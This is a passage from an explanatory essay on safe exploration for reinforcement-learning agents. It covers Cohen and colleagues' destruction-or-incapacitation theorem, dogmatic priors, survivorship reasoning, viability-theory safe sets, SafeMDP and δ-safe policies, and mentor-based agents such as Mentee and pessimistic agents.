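With probability 1, therefore, either something destroys the agent or a time comes after which it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself with any fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A chess program that can't destroy itself isn't incapacitated in any ordinary sense, but they argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose this ability only by losing many others. They point out that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the capacity for self-destruction.

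Because the theorem holds for any event, a robot that keeps getting chances to burn down the building will eventually do that too.

For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem covers only situations whose share of the agent's time doesn't shrink to zero. Suppose the robot passes the shaft only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A strongly asymptotically optimal robot must still jump, but the theorem no longer shows that a weakly asymptotically optimal one must.

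### How much the theorem proves

People already knew that agents designed to keep regret low in ergodic worlds fall into traps in worlds that have them. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement, so it is more surprising that it leads to the same result. Leike had similarly argued in his 2016 thesis that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains treasure.

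The theorem doesn't specify when the agent will be destroyed because, as Leike points out, asymptotic standards don't constrain what an agent does in any finite number of steps. An asymptotically optimal agent could stick to safe actions for its first trillion steps, longer than most machines last. But then we could infer nothing from its asymptotic optimality about how well it does in practice.

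In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter objected to the demand that the agent do well in every computable world, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that we know this won't happen, so we can do well without trying everything. Cohen replied that we are only pretty sure it won't. He added that more realistic kinds of uncertainty also force us to choose between giving up knowledge that might have led to better policies and destroying ourselves. Slowing down science in certain dangerous areas would be an example of giving up knowledge to stay safe.

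The commenter is right about the proof, which depends on worlds where a fourth jump into a shaft brings endless reward for no reason. An agent that knows the laws of physics can dismiss those worlds. But the two button worlds can have the same laws and differ only in how someone wired the buttons, so Cohen is right that such an agent still has to choose between safety and knowledge. The theorem no longer proves that exploring ends in the agent's destruction, though. The agent may face only a few dangerous choices, each with a risk it can estimate.

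### When trying is no longer worth it

Another commenter asked why an agent shouldn't just maximise its expected reward and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. AIXI does this, and Hutter once conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau has since proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can be weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable world. This surprised them, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents strike a sensible balance between exploring and using what they know.

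The reason is that a Bayesian agent may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable in view of their theorem, and they give an example with two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives no reward before some unknown step i and a reward of 1 from then on, but it may never start giving rewards. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to "never" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each step i, which is 1/4 for step 0 and 1/12 for step 1. Each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the weights add up to 1, the present step has a weight of 0.1 and all future steps together have 0.9.

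Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 0, and goes back to action 0 for good if it gets nothing. The expected value is

1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

Never trying action 1 is worth 0.5, so an agent that maximises expected reward must explore at some point early in its life.

Now suppose that it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 will ever pay falls to 1/103. Even if we assume that action 1 starts paying in time for the next try whenever it pays at all, that try is worth at most

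102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than 0.5. The agent will never try action 1 again, and if the action starts to pay at step 5,000, the agent will never find out.

A failed try in this example loses the agent only half a point of reward. Suppose instead that action 1 kills the agent if taken before step i and gives a reward of 1 from then on. A try at step 0 is then worth only 1/4. Waiting improves the odds, since the action may become safe in the meantime, but the probability that it is already safe rises towards 1/2 without reaching it. A try is therefore always worth less than the 0.5 the agent can get without risk, so the agent will never try action 1, even in a world where it was safe from the start.

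However, maximising expected reward doesn't always make an agent cautious. If the robot at the three buttons thinks the left button has a 60% chance of giving a reward and a 40% chance of killing it, pressing that button is worth 0.6. The safe button is worth 0.5, so the robot will press the left one. It would press the safe button if that were worth 0.7. How much danger such an agent accepts depends on how much reward it can get safely, as well as on what it believes.

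### A fear that no experience can remove

An agent's prior can also stop it from exploring at all. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow almost any policy they choose.

Call the chosen policy π. It might be to stay in the corridor and press the safe button forever. Leike and Hutter start with AIXI's usual mixture of computable worlds, ξ, and add a world ν that punishes disobedience. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces the same observations and rewards as ξ. After the first action that departs from π, it gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

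½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number.

ν and ξ make identical predictions as long as the agent follows π, so nothing it observes while doing so can change their relative weights. The agent keeps giving ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε). If it departs from π, it can get a reward only if ν is false, so the expected value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent will therefore follow π whenever it expects a value above ε from doing so.

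If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure from π leads to hell, so it will keep following π even if it expects a life worth only 2% of the best possible one. It will depart only if it expects so little from π that it has almost nothing to lose. Watching a thousand other robots leave the corridor safely wouldn't help the agent, because it would see exactly the same thing in ν, where only its own departure is punished.

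Leike's thesis gives another example, in which the agent earns a point for each binary digit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make the agent keep following a policy that gets only every third digit right, although random guessing would get half right.

Leike considers such priors unnatural, since someone has to build the threat into them by hand. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of programming language, so one could call a prior natural if its language is close to an ordinary one. However, the language behind a dogmatic prior with an ε of 0.01 is close in at least one direction, since an ordinary program needs only 7 extra bits to run in it.

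The dogmatic agent's fear might be correct. In a world where leaving the corridor is fatal, it survives and a more curious agent dies, though both may have had the same evidence. In the online discussion, Cohen said that almost every policy maximises expected reward under some prior, so telling an agent to maximise expected reward doesn't determine how much it will explore. This is one reason he and his co-authors would leave exploration to a mentor.

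### What a run of safe tries shows

An agent that takes a risk and survives does learn something about it. If each try kills with probability p, the chance of surviving n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 safe tries, an agent can say with 95% confidence that the risk per try is below 3%, since any greater risk would have killed it by now with a probability of more than 95%. After 1,000 safe tries, the bound falls to 0.3%. A Bayesian who starts out treating every value of p as equally likely arrives at almost the same bound, and puts the risk of the next try at 1/(n + 2), or about 1% after 100 safe tries.

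Trying things and surviving is a dangerous way to learn what is lethal. To show that a risk is below 1 in 1,000, an agent has to survive about 3,000 tries. If the risk is exactly 1 in 1,000, the agent has a 95% chance of dying before it finishes.

The rule also assumes that every try carries the same risk, independently of the others. A robot that has crossed a rusty floor 100 times may be in more danger on the next crossing than on the first, because each crossing weakened the floor. The rule further assumes that a fatal try kills the agent before the agent counts it as safe. A person who eats 100 unfamiliar mushrooms in an afternoon and feels fine at dinner can't yet conclude much, since some mushroom poisons take many hours to cause symptoms.

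Viteri and colleagues describe an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. They give "never" a probability of 1/2, and each possible delay half the probability of the one before. After ten silent ticks, the probability that the alarm will ever ring falls to 1 in 1,025. If the alarm were a bomb, an agent that accepted a risk of 1 in 1,000 could now treat it as safe enough. But the bomb might still go off later, however long the silence lasts. Viteri and colleagues prove that no method based on a finite period of silence can do better than a coin toss in every possible world at deciding whether the alarm will ever ring.

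The "95% confidence" in the rule of three means less than usual when a failure kills the agent that is counting. If the true risk is 5% per try, only about six robots in 1,000 survive 100 tries. Those six are the only ones left to use the rule, and all of them will wrongly conclude that the risk is below 3%.

### Are survivors' records biased?

In 2010 the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued, in *Anthropic Shadow*, that humanity is in a similar position. Scientists estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, giant volcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars from how often each has happened. But nobody can find a catastrophe in their own planet's past that would have prevented them from existing. Ćirković and his colleagues concluded that these estimates are too low, especially for the most destructive events.

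Suppose a catastrophe happens in each period with probability P and, when it does, wipes out all observers with probability Q. Among the periods that observers survive, the share with a catastrophe is

P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ).

If P is 1/2 and Q is 0.9, this is 1/11, so survivors see a catastrophe in about 9% of periods, although the true rate is 50%. If Q is 1, they never see one, however common such catastrophes are.

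The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that we could not discover such a catastrophe in our past, but he denies that this biases our estimates as survivorship bias does. Suppose our record covers 11 periods with one catastrophe, and we know that Q is 0.9. Correcting for the shadow with the formula above gives a P of 1/2. But our chance of surviving all 11 periods would have been about 0.14% with a P of 1/2, and about 39% with a P of 1/11. Our survival therefore favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. If we count both the record and our survival as evidence, the best estimate is 1/11, the same as if we had made no correction for the shadow.

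The dispute depends on whether observers may treat their own survival as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen, all of whom miss. Most people would think the prisoner should suspect that they meant to miss. But he could also say that his survival needs no explanation, since he would not be alive to wonder about it if they had hit him.

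One could reply that the universe may contain so many planets that some would have survivors even if catastrophes were common, and only survivors ask the question. Common catastrophes would leave far fewer survivors, but philosophers disagree about whether this matters to someone who already knows they survived.

The robot pressing the buttons has an easier problem because it existed before its first press. It could work out in advance how likely it was to survive in each possible world, so it can treat its survival like any other observation.

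One way humanity can get around the dispute is to look at places where a catastrophe would not have killed us. The Moon's craters record asteroid impacts in our part of the solar system, and observers on Earth would have survived those impacts and been able to count the craters.

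## Can an agent keep itself alive while knowing only part of its world?

An agent that assumes nothing about its world can't conclude that any action is safe, but it doesn't need a complete description of its world to do so. Knowing a limit on how bad things can get may be enough. For example, someone who knows that the sea never rises above a certain line on the shore can sleep safely above that line without being able to predict the tides.

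A limit of this kind is knowledge about the laws. It rules out the worlds in which anything can happen, so an action can be safe in every remaining world.

### The safe set

A safe set is a set of states in which the agent always has some action that keeps it inside the set, whatever the unknown parts of the world do. Write f(x, a, w) for the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state x and a disturbance w occurs, such as a gust of wind or another driver's mistake. The agent has to know f and which disturbances are possible, but not which of them will occur or how likely each one is. A set S of states in which the agent is alive is safe if

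for every x in S, there is an action a such that f(x, a, w) is in S for every possible w.

An agent that starts in S and always picks such an action never leaves S, so it never dies. The union of all the safe sets in a world is also safe, so every world has a largest safe set, though it may be empty.

In engineering, Bertsekas (1972) studied this problem in *Infinite time reachability of state-space regions by using feedback control*, asking when an uncertain system can be kept inside a given region forever. The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin later developed a general theory of staying within limits, which he outlined in *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (1982). The viability kernel is the largest set of states from which an agent can stay within its limits. The robust viability kernel is the largest set from which it can do so under every possible disturbance.

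A simple procedure finds the largest safe set. Start with every state in which the agent is alive, and call this S₀. Then repeat the following step:

Sₙ₊₁ = all states x in Sₙ that have an action a such that f(x, a, w) is in Sₙ for every possible w.

After n rounds, the remaining states are those from which the agent can be sure of surviving n steps. In a world with finitely many states, some round eventually removes nothing, and the states left then form the largest safe set. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) points out that the procedure approaches this set from above, so stopping early can leave unsafe states in the result and make the world look safer than it is.

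The agent can list its safe actions by keeping every action that leads back into the safe set under every possible disturbance. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) applies the removal procedure directly to state-action pairs, which produces both the safe set and the list of safe actions.

### A cliff and a gust

Suppose an agent stands somewhere on a path with positions 1 to 10. There is a cliff at 0 and a wall at 10. At each step, the agent moves by −1, 0 or +1, and then a gust of wind moves it by at most 1 in either direction. It can't pass through the wall, but if it reaches 0, it dies.

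The agent knows nothing else about the wind, so the gusts might be random or come from an enemy who wants the agent dead. There are about 10⁴⁷⁷ possible sequences of gusts over 1,000 steps, but the agent doesn't have to consider them one by one.

The procedure starts with all ten positions. At position 1, the agent can move to 2, and the worst gust then takes it back to 1. At any other position, it can stay where it is, and the worst gust moves it one step closer to the cliff but leaves it alive. The first round therefore removes no positions, so all ten are safe.

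| Position | Move −1 | Move 0 | Move +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | falls at once | a gust may push it over | safe |
| 2 | a gust may push it over | safe | safe |
| 3 to 10 | safe | safe | safe |

Three of the 30 combinations of position and move could kill the agent. The other 27 are safe in every possible world, as long as the agent keeps choosing safe moves. The agent knows a limit on the size of the gusts but no law that predicts them.

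In this world the agent doesn't need to know where it is. If it always moves +1, a gust can at most cancel the move or push it from the wall back to 9, so it never falls. If there were a second cliff at 11 instead of a wall, the agent would need some information about its position, because the only safe move would be +1 at position 1 and −1 at position 10. A sensor that is wrong by at most one position would be enough. If the sensor could be wrong by five, an agent whose first reading was 5 might be at either edge, and no single move would be safe at both. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, showed how to design controllers that keep a system within a region when both the disturbances and the observation errors are uncertain.

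Now suppose gusts on the path with the wall can move the agent by 2. At position 1, the agent's best move is to 2, but the worst gust then pushes it over the cliff, so the first round removes position 1. At position 2, the agent can move to 3, but a gust may push it back to 1, which is no longer in the set, so the second round removes position 2. The third round removes position 3, and so on, until the ninth round removes the last two positions and leaves the safe set empty. Even an agent that starts at the wall could be dead after nine steps.

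The safety of every position therefore depends only on whether the agent can move as far as the wind can push it, and a small error about how far the wind can push reverses the answer. If the agent could move by 2 at each step, all ten positions would be safe again.

When the safe set is empty, the agent can't guarantee its survival on what it knows, but it may still survive for a long time. Suppose it learned that each step's gust was equally likely to be any of the five from −2 to 2, independently of the others. If it started at the wall and always moved +1, it would last about 239,000 steps on average, and its chance of surviving the first 1,000 would be about 99.6%. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) defines a safe set for this case, which contains every state from which some strategy keeps the agent within its limits with at least a chosen probability. For 1,000 steps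 and a probability of 99%, this set contains position 10, although the robust safe set is empty. But to use this weaker standard, the agent needs to know how likely each gust is as well as how strong the gusts can be.

### Loose limits and coarse grids

An agent can protect itself against errors in its limit by making the limit wider, but this shrinks its safe set. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara, 2017) measured the effect for an outbreak of dengue, a disease spread by mosquitoes. The state was the share of people and of mosquitoes carrying the virus, and the action was how much insecticide to spray each day. The planner had to keep infections at or below 1 in 100,000 people for 60 days, a requirement that takes the place of staying alive.

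They first used a single value for each of the two infection rates, fitted to a 2013 outbreak in Cali, Colombia. When they let the rates vary within a range, a large share of the previously safe states became unsafe. Doubling the range shrank the safe set further. An official who ignored the uncertainty would have judged many unsafe starting points to be safe.

But these ranges were extremely wide. One ran from 0 to 5 per day and the other from 0 to 25, while both fitted values were below 0.08. The calculation also allowed the rates to jump from one extreme to the other overnight, which Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara say is one reason the safe sets are small. If the planner knew the rates change slowly, more starting points might be safe.

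A world with continuous positions and speeds has too many states to check one by one, so people usually calculate the safe set on a grid of sample points. This introduces another error, because a real state rarely falls exactly on a grid point. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that the standard calculation may label unsafe states as safe on any finite grid. The paper offers a method that may label safe states as unsafe but never unsafe states as safe, however coarse the grid.

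Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, use another remedy, which treats rounding error as a disturbance. If every state lies within a distance r of a grid point, and one step can magnify a distance by at most a factor of L, then rounding can misplace the next state by at most L × r. They add a disturbance of this size to the model and calculate the set of states from which the agent can stay alive despite it.

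The method was tested on model race cars about 10 centimetres long. The state was the car's position, direction and speed. Only about 35% of the grid points on the track were in the calculated safe set. Most of the others were points where the car was still on the track but, in the model, was certain to leave it later.

The controllers that stayed inside a safe set were also faster in simulation. They took between 8.39 and 8.60 seconds per lap, while a controller that planned three moves ahead without a safe set took 8.77 seconds on average. Because they could discard dangerous plans immediately, their median planning time fell from about 44 milliseconds to about 1. But calculating the safe set beforehand took between 5 and 110 hours, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state.

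Three of the four controllers with a safe set still left the permitted area, though never for more than 6 of the 10,000 time steps. The controller without a safe set left it for 10. Liniger and Lygeros had calculated the safe sets using a simplified model in which the car could change its speed instantly, and the guarantee holds only if the model matches the car.

For problems with many quantities, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reach-Avoid-Stay Problems* (2024) trains neural networks to approximate the robust safe set. An agent that relies on this approximation also has to trust that the network has correctly labelled the states the agent will visit.

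### Learning outward from a safe action

So far, the agent has had its limit from the start and learned nothing. In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' theorem that thorough exploration ends in destruction or incapacity, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that some exploration can still be safe. An agent with a model it has good reason to trust can look for things it is uncertain about but confident will do no permanent harm. For example, he often tries new foods without knowing how much he will like them, but he is quite confident that none will poison him.

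An agent can use the same idea to find out more about what is safe. It needs one action that it knows to be safe and a limit on how fast the danger can change between similar actions. Suppose a robot can set its motor to any speed on a dial, and the motor burns out for good above 100 °C. The robot knows that setting 20 is safe, and it measures 60 °C there. It also knows that the temperature never changes by more than 2 degrees per unit on the dial. At setting x, the temperature is therefore at most

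60 + 2 × (x − 20),

which stays at or below 100 for every setting up to 40. The robot has tried one setting and can certify 20 more above it.

The robot next tries setting 40 and measures 85 °C, which is below the worst case. It has 15 degrees to spare, enough for another 7.5 units, so it can try 47. If it measures 92 °C there, it can go on to 51. Suppose the true limit is 55 and the temperature rises by 1 degree per unit from 40 onward. The robot then roughly halves the remaining distance with each test and can get as close to 55 as it likes without crossing it. If its thermometer could be wrong by 3 degrees, it would have to add 3 to each reading, and its first certificate would end at 38.5.

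In 2015, Yanan Sui, Alkis Gotovos, Joel Burdick and Andreas Krause proposed a method of this kind for finding a machine's best setting without ever trying an unsafe one. Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Krause then used it to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. The method models the unknown danger as a Gaussian process, which estimates the danger of every setting with a margin of error. The margin is narrow near settings the machine has tried and wider farther away.

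None of this helps the robot with the two unknown buttons, because there is no setting between them and the effect of one button doesn't limit what the other could do.

### When mistakes can't be undone

A robot can usually turn a dial back, but it may not be able to climb out of a crater it has walked into. It therefore has to check whether it can return from a place as well as whether the place is safe.

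Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids this question by assuming that the world is ergodic, which means that the agent can recover from every mistake. The R-MAX algorithm, for example, gives the agent an imaginary bonus for trying any action whose results it doesn't know well enough. This is an efficient way to learn in an ergodic world, but if the world has traps, the bonus leads the agent into them. According to *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012), researchers present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption, but it rarely holds in interesting practical problems.

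Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use "ergodic" in a related sense in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*. They call rewards ergodic if the average over many agents at one moment equals the average over time for one agent that lives forever. Their example is a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route through a crowd takes 10 steps, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe detour takes 20 steps.

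The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the detour earns 80, so a learner that compares averages for a single trip picks the direct route. But a robot that always takes the direct route earns an average of only 8,910 points before it is destroyed. A robot that always takes the detour passes that total on its 112th trip.

Baumann and colleagues note that the classical definition of an ergodic world is quite restrictive, since it covers every fixed policy the agent might follow. Recent work gets good results from weaker conditions, such as that the agent can reach the part of the world where the best policy operates from every state, but a world where the agent can die doesn't meet this condition either.

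*REVERSAL-BENCH* measures how learning methods perform as mistakes become harder to undo. In one simulated task, a robot arm moves objects around a table and cannot retrieve any that fall off. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with a lost object rose from 10% to 95%. The experimenters then put a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects fell just as often, but no run ended with one lost. The task was as difficult as before, so the earlier runs failed because the robot could not undo its mistakes.

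In a simpler task where robots had to pass a trap, those using methods designed to respect safety limits also fell into it. They had to learn where the danger was without a safe set or a limit from which to work one out.

Recognising a trap from recorded experience is also difficult. One approach trains a classifier to tell whether a recording is running forward or backward, on the theory that irreversible events look strange in reverse. But this can't distinguish an object lying on the floor out of reach from one resting harmlessly on the table, because both look the same in either direction.

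### Keeping a way home

Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to keep a minimum chance of returning to its starting point, rather than assuming that every mistake is reversible. A policy is "δ-safe" if there is a second policy that would bring the agent back with a probability of at least δ when it is recalled at a random time. This probability takes into account the agent's uncertainty about its world.

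A way home must exist, and the agent must also know which way it is. Suppose a robot is considering whether to go through a one-way door into a room with two exits. One exit leads home and the other opens onto a shaft, but the robot can't tell which is which. A safe way back exists in either case, yet the robot has only an even chance of taking it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works across the worlds the agent considers possible.

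They also argue that when some risk is acceptable, safety is a property of whole policies, not of single states or actions. Suppose a bridge has a 5% chance of collapsing each time a robot crosses it. The robot has about a 90% chance of completing one round trip, but only a 36% chance of completing ten. Whether crossing is acceptable therefore depends on how often the robot plans to do it. On the path beside the cliff, by contrast, a safe move carries no risk, so it stays safe however often the agent makes it.

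Finding out whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so probably no method can do it quickly for every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel instead calculate a lower bound on the probability of getting home. Their agent never accepts a plan that fails the requirement, but may reject some that meet it.

In one of their test worlds, each square of a grid has a height from 1 to 5. The robot can drop down any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of neighbouring squares. At one point, a step east would let it see much more, but one of the five possible heights of an unseen square would block its way back, so the step is safe with a probability of 80%. A robot with δ = 1 doesn't take the step, but one with a low enough δ does. The lower bound overstates the risk by a factor of two here, so even the second robot is more cautious than it has to be.

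They then simulated a rover for 15,000 steps on a map of real Martian terrain measuring 2 kilometres by 1. Radio signals take many minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to judge for itself where it can safely go. They measured success by how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain fell.

| Required probability of getting home (δ) | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
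| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Even the most cautious of the other three learned more than twice as much. Among those three, though, rovers that accepted more risk learned more, and exploration was impossible with δ = 1.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combined the requirement of a way home with the method of learning outward from a safe action. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, starts in a small set of states that it knows to be safe. It adds a new state only if the state meets three conditions:

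- The measurements so far and the limit on how fast danger can change show that the state is safe.
- The agent can reach it from the states already in the set.
- The agent can get back to those states by a path that is also safe.

It then measures the danger at the most uncertain state that might let it enlarge the set, and repeats the process. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability as close to 1 as the user chooses, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually explores nearly everything it could have reached safely. This probability covers the entire exploration, so the risk doesn't grow with the number of steps.

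They tested the algorithm on a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a steep hill in one corner and a crater in another. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, and they set the safety threshold at 25. SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. When they removed the requirement that the rover be able to return, it soon got stuck. When they removed the slope limit, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe climb.

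This test doesn't confirm the theorem, because the rover used less cautious settings than the theorem requires. Those settings were meant to keep it safe at each step rather than over the whole exploration. Turchetta and colleagues explain that a guarantee over many steps makes the agent conservative, since each step beyond the known area uses up part of the total risk of failure it is allowed.

### What the agent takes on trust

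Each of these methods gives the agent some knowledge before it starts. SafeMDP needs a safe starting point, without which Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration hopeless. It also assumes that the agent knows where each action leads, that its measurement errors are limited, and that similar places are similarly dangerous. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent needs a prior that gives the real dangers enough weight. All of these methods rely on someone correctly specifying what counts as unsafe, because a rover that checks only slopes, for example, can still sink into soft sand.

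The limit is the hardest part to justify. Suppose that between settings 30 and 40, a vibration makes the robot's motor heat up by 10 degrees per unit instead of 2. The robot certified every setting up to 40 after its first measurement, but it would burn out if it went straight to 35. Similarly, an agent that has seen a thousand calm days still can't be certain that the wind on the path will never move it by 2.

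An agent can sometimes test its limit where an error would do no harm. If the robot turns the dial one unit at a time, it will notice a rise of 10 degrees while the motor is still cool enough to survive, and it can turn back. If the agent on the path stays near the wall, it can learn from a gust of 2 that its limit was wrong and still end up at position 8. If its limit were right, positions 1 and 10 would be equally safe, but a gust of 2 could kill it at position 1. An agent that doubts its limit should therefore keep a larger margin than it calculates it needs.

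An agent can't test everything for itself, because it must already rely on some knowledge when it takes its first action. Animals inherit some of this knowledge, and engineers build it into robots. Shah's confidence about new food presumably comes from knowing that other people have eaten it and survived, so a mentor or a crowd of strangers can supply what an agent could not safely find out alone.

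An agent that explores only what it can certify will also leave many harmless actions untried. If the robot's motor ran cool again between settings 70 and 90, perhaps because a fan switched on, the robot would never find out. It can't certify any setting above 55, and it can't use its limit to skip over the dangerous ones. Turchetta and colleagues' rover stayed away from some safe areas near the crater because it had too little data to be confident they were safe. And if the agent on the path believes that gusts can reach 2 when they never exceed 1, it will find that all 30 combinations are possibly lethal, so its caution will give it no reason to walk away from the cliff.

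## Can someone else supply the knowledge the agent lacks?

A robot alone with the two unknown buttons has to guess, because both worlds look the same until it presses a button. A mentor who knows the wiring would press the left button in one world and the right in the other, so if the robot lets the mentor choose first, it learns which button is lethal without anyone pressing it. If the mentor is wrong one time in a hundred, the robot's risk of death on the first press is 1% instead of 50%.

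### A mentor who avoids traps

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a limit on regret for an agent that can ask a mentor for help in a world with traps. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the laws of a world with finitely many states and how the mentor behaves there. At each step the agent either acts or delegates. When it delegates, the mentor chooses the action, and the agent sees the choice and its result.

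Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that lowers what the agent can achieve in the long run, so the mentor never enters a trap. In every state, the mentor must also have at least a small probability of taking the best action.

The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take the same action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action can't be a trap under any of them, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates the choice to the mentor. If the mentor then takes the action in doubt, the agent can rule out every hypothesis under which that action is a trap. If the mentor does something else, the hypothesis the agent was following becomes less likely, because under that hypothesis the mentor should sometimes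 take the action.

The mentor has to be safe, but it can be quite bad at earning rewards. Suppose the robot has the two unknown buttons and the safe one that gives 0.5, and its mentor presses the safe button nine times in ten and the rewarding button one time in ten. The robot delegates until the mentor first presses an unknown button, which takes ten tries on average. From then on the robot presses that button and earns 1 at every step, while the mentor averages 0.55.

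If the agent plans about H steps ahead, Kosoy's bound on its total regret grows like H^(3/4), and the bound on how many times it delegates grows like H^(1/4). Planning 10,000 times further ahead therefore multiplies the bound on delegations by 10 and the bound on total regret by 1,000, so the bound on regret per step falls to a tenth. Some risk remains because the agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, and it might drop the true one.

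### Deferring when there is something to learn

Kosoy's method needs a finite list of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for any computable world, and it leaves all its exploring to a mentor. Mentee appears in the same paper as their proof that thorough exploration ends in destruction or incapacity.

Mentee assigns probabilities to possible worlds and to policies the mentor might follow. At each step it calculates how much it expects to learn by watching the mentor for various lengths of time. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer to the mentor. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but its true policy must be among those Mentee considers.

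Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to the mentor shrinks to zero, and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same point. Mentee starts with a finite number of bits of uncertainty, which limits how much it can learn. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can predict the results of copying the mentor and would notice if its own plan did worse.

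Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee doesn't penalise past mistakes, so Mentee can meet it even when it is stuck in a trap. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee explores safely. It could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

They tested Mentee on a simulated 10 by 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that fell into a trap lost 30 points at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Three agents without a mentor kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it earned more than any of those three agents and more than its mentor.

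### Planning for the worst plausible world

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) changed how an agent chooses so that it is also careful when it acts alone. Their agent lists the possible worlds from most to least probable until the list covers more than a share β of the total probability, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those worlds.

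Suppose a robot at the three buttons assigns a 60% probability to the world where the left button gives a reward and the right one kills, and 40% to the reverse. If it maximises expected reward, it presses the left button. A pessimistic robot with the same beliefs and β = 0.95 has to list both worlds. Each unknown button is worth 0 in one of them, so it presses the safe button. With β = 0.5, it lists only the first world and presses the left button.

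Pessimism alone would keep the robot at the safe button forever. So the agent also draws one possible world and one possible mentor at random, according to its current probabilities, and calculates the reward that mentor would get in that world. It defers to the mentor if that reward exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin. If the robot is sure that its mentor knows the rewarding button, it compares the mentor's reward of 1 with its own worst case of 0.5. With margins spread evenly between 0 and 2, it defers a quarter of the time, and the first time it defers, it learns which button gives the reward. The agent also defers whenever its worst case is 0, as it would be if there were no safe button.

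Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of deferring shrinks to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, for any event within a chosen class of complexity, designers can set β high enough that the agent never makes the event happen for the first time, with a probability as close to 1 as they like. They don't need to know how to describe the event. This guarantee is well suited to death, since no living agent's history contains its own death.

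The mentor can still cause the event, though, and the full calculation is too demanding to do in general. Doing only what the mentor has already done in the same state would take much less computation, but in a complex world an agent hardly ever meets exactly the same state twice, and an action that was safe last time may no longer be safe.

### Surviving every round

An agent could instead rely on what the mentor did in similar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, built a model around this idea that doesn't need probabilities for whole worlds. In each round the agent meets a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what to do. The payoff μ is the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product

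μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

Most learning theory adds up payoffs, which can hide a disaster. If an agent gets a payoff of 1 in each of 999 rounds and 0 in the one round that kills it, its average payoff is still 0.999.

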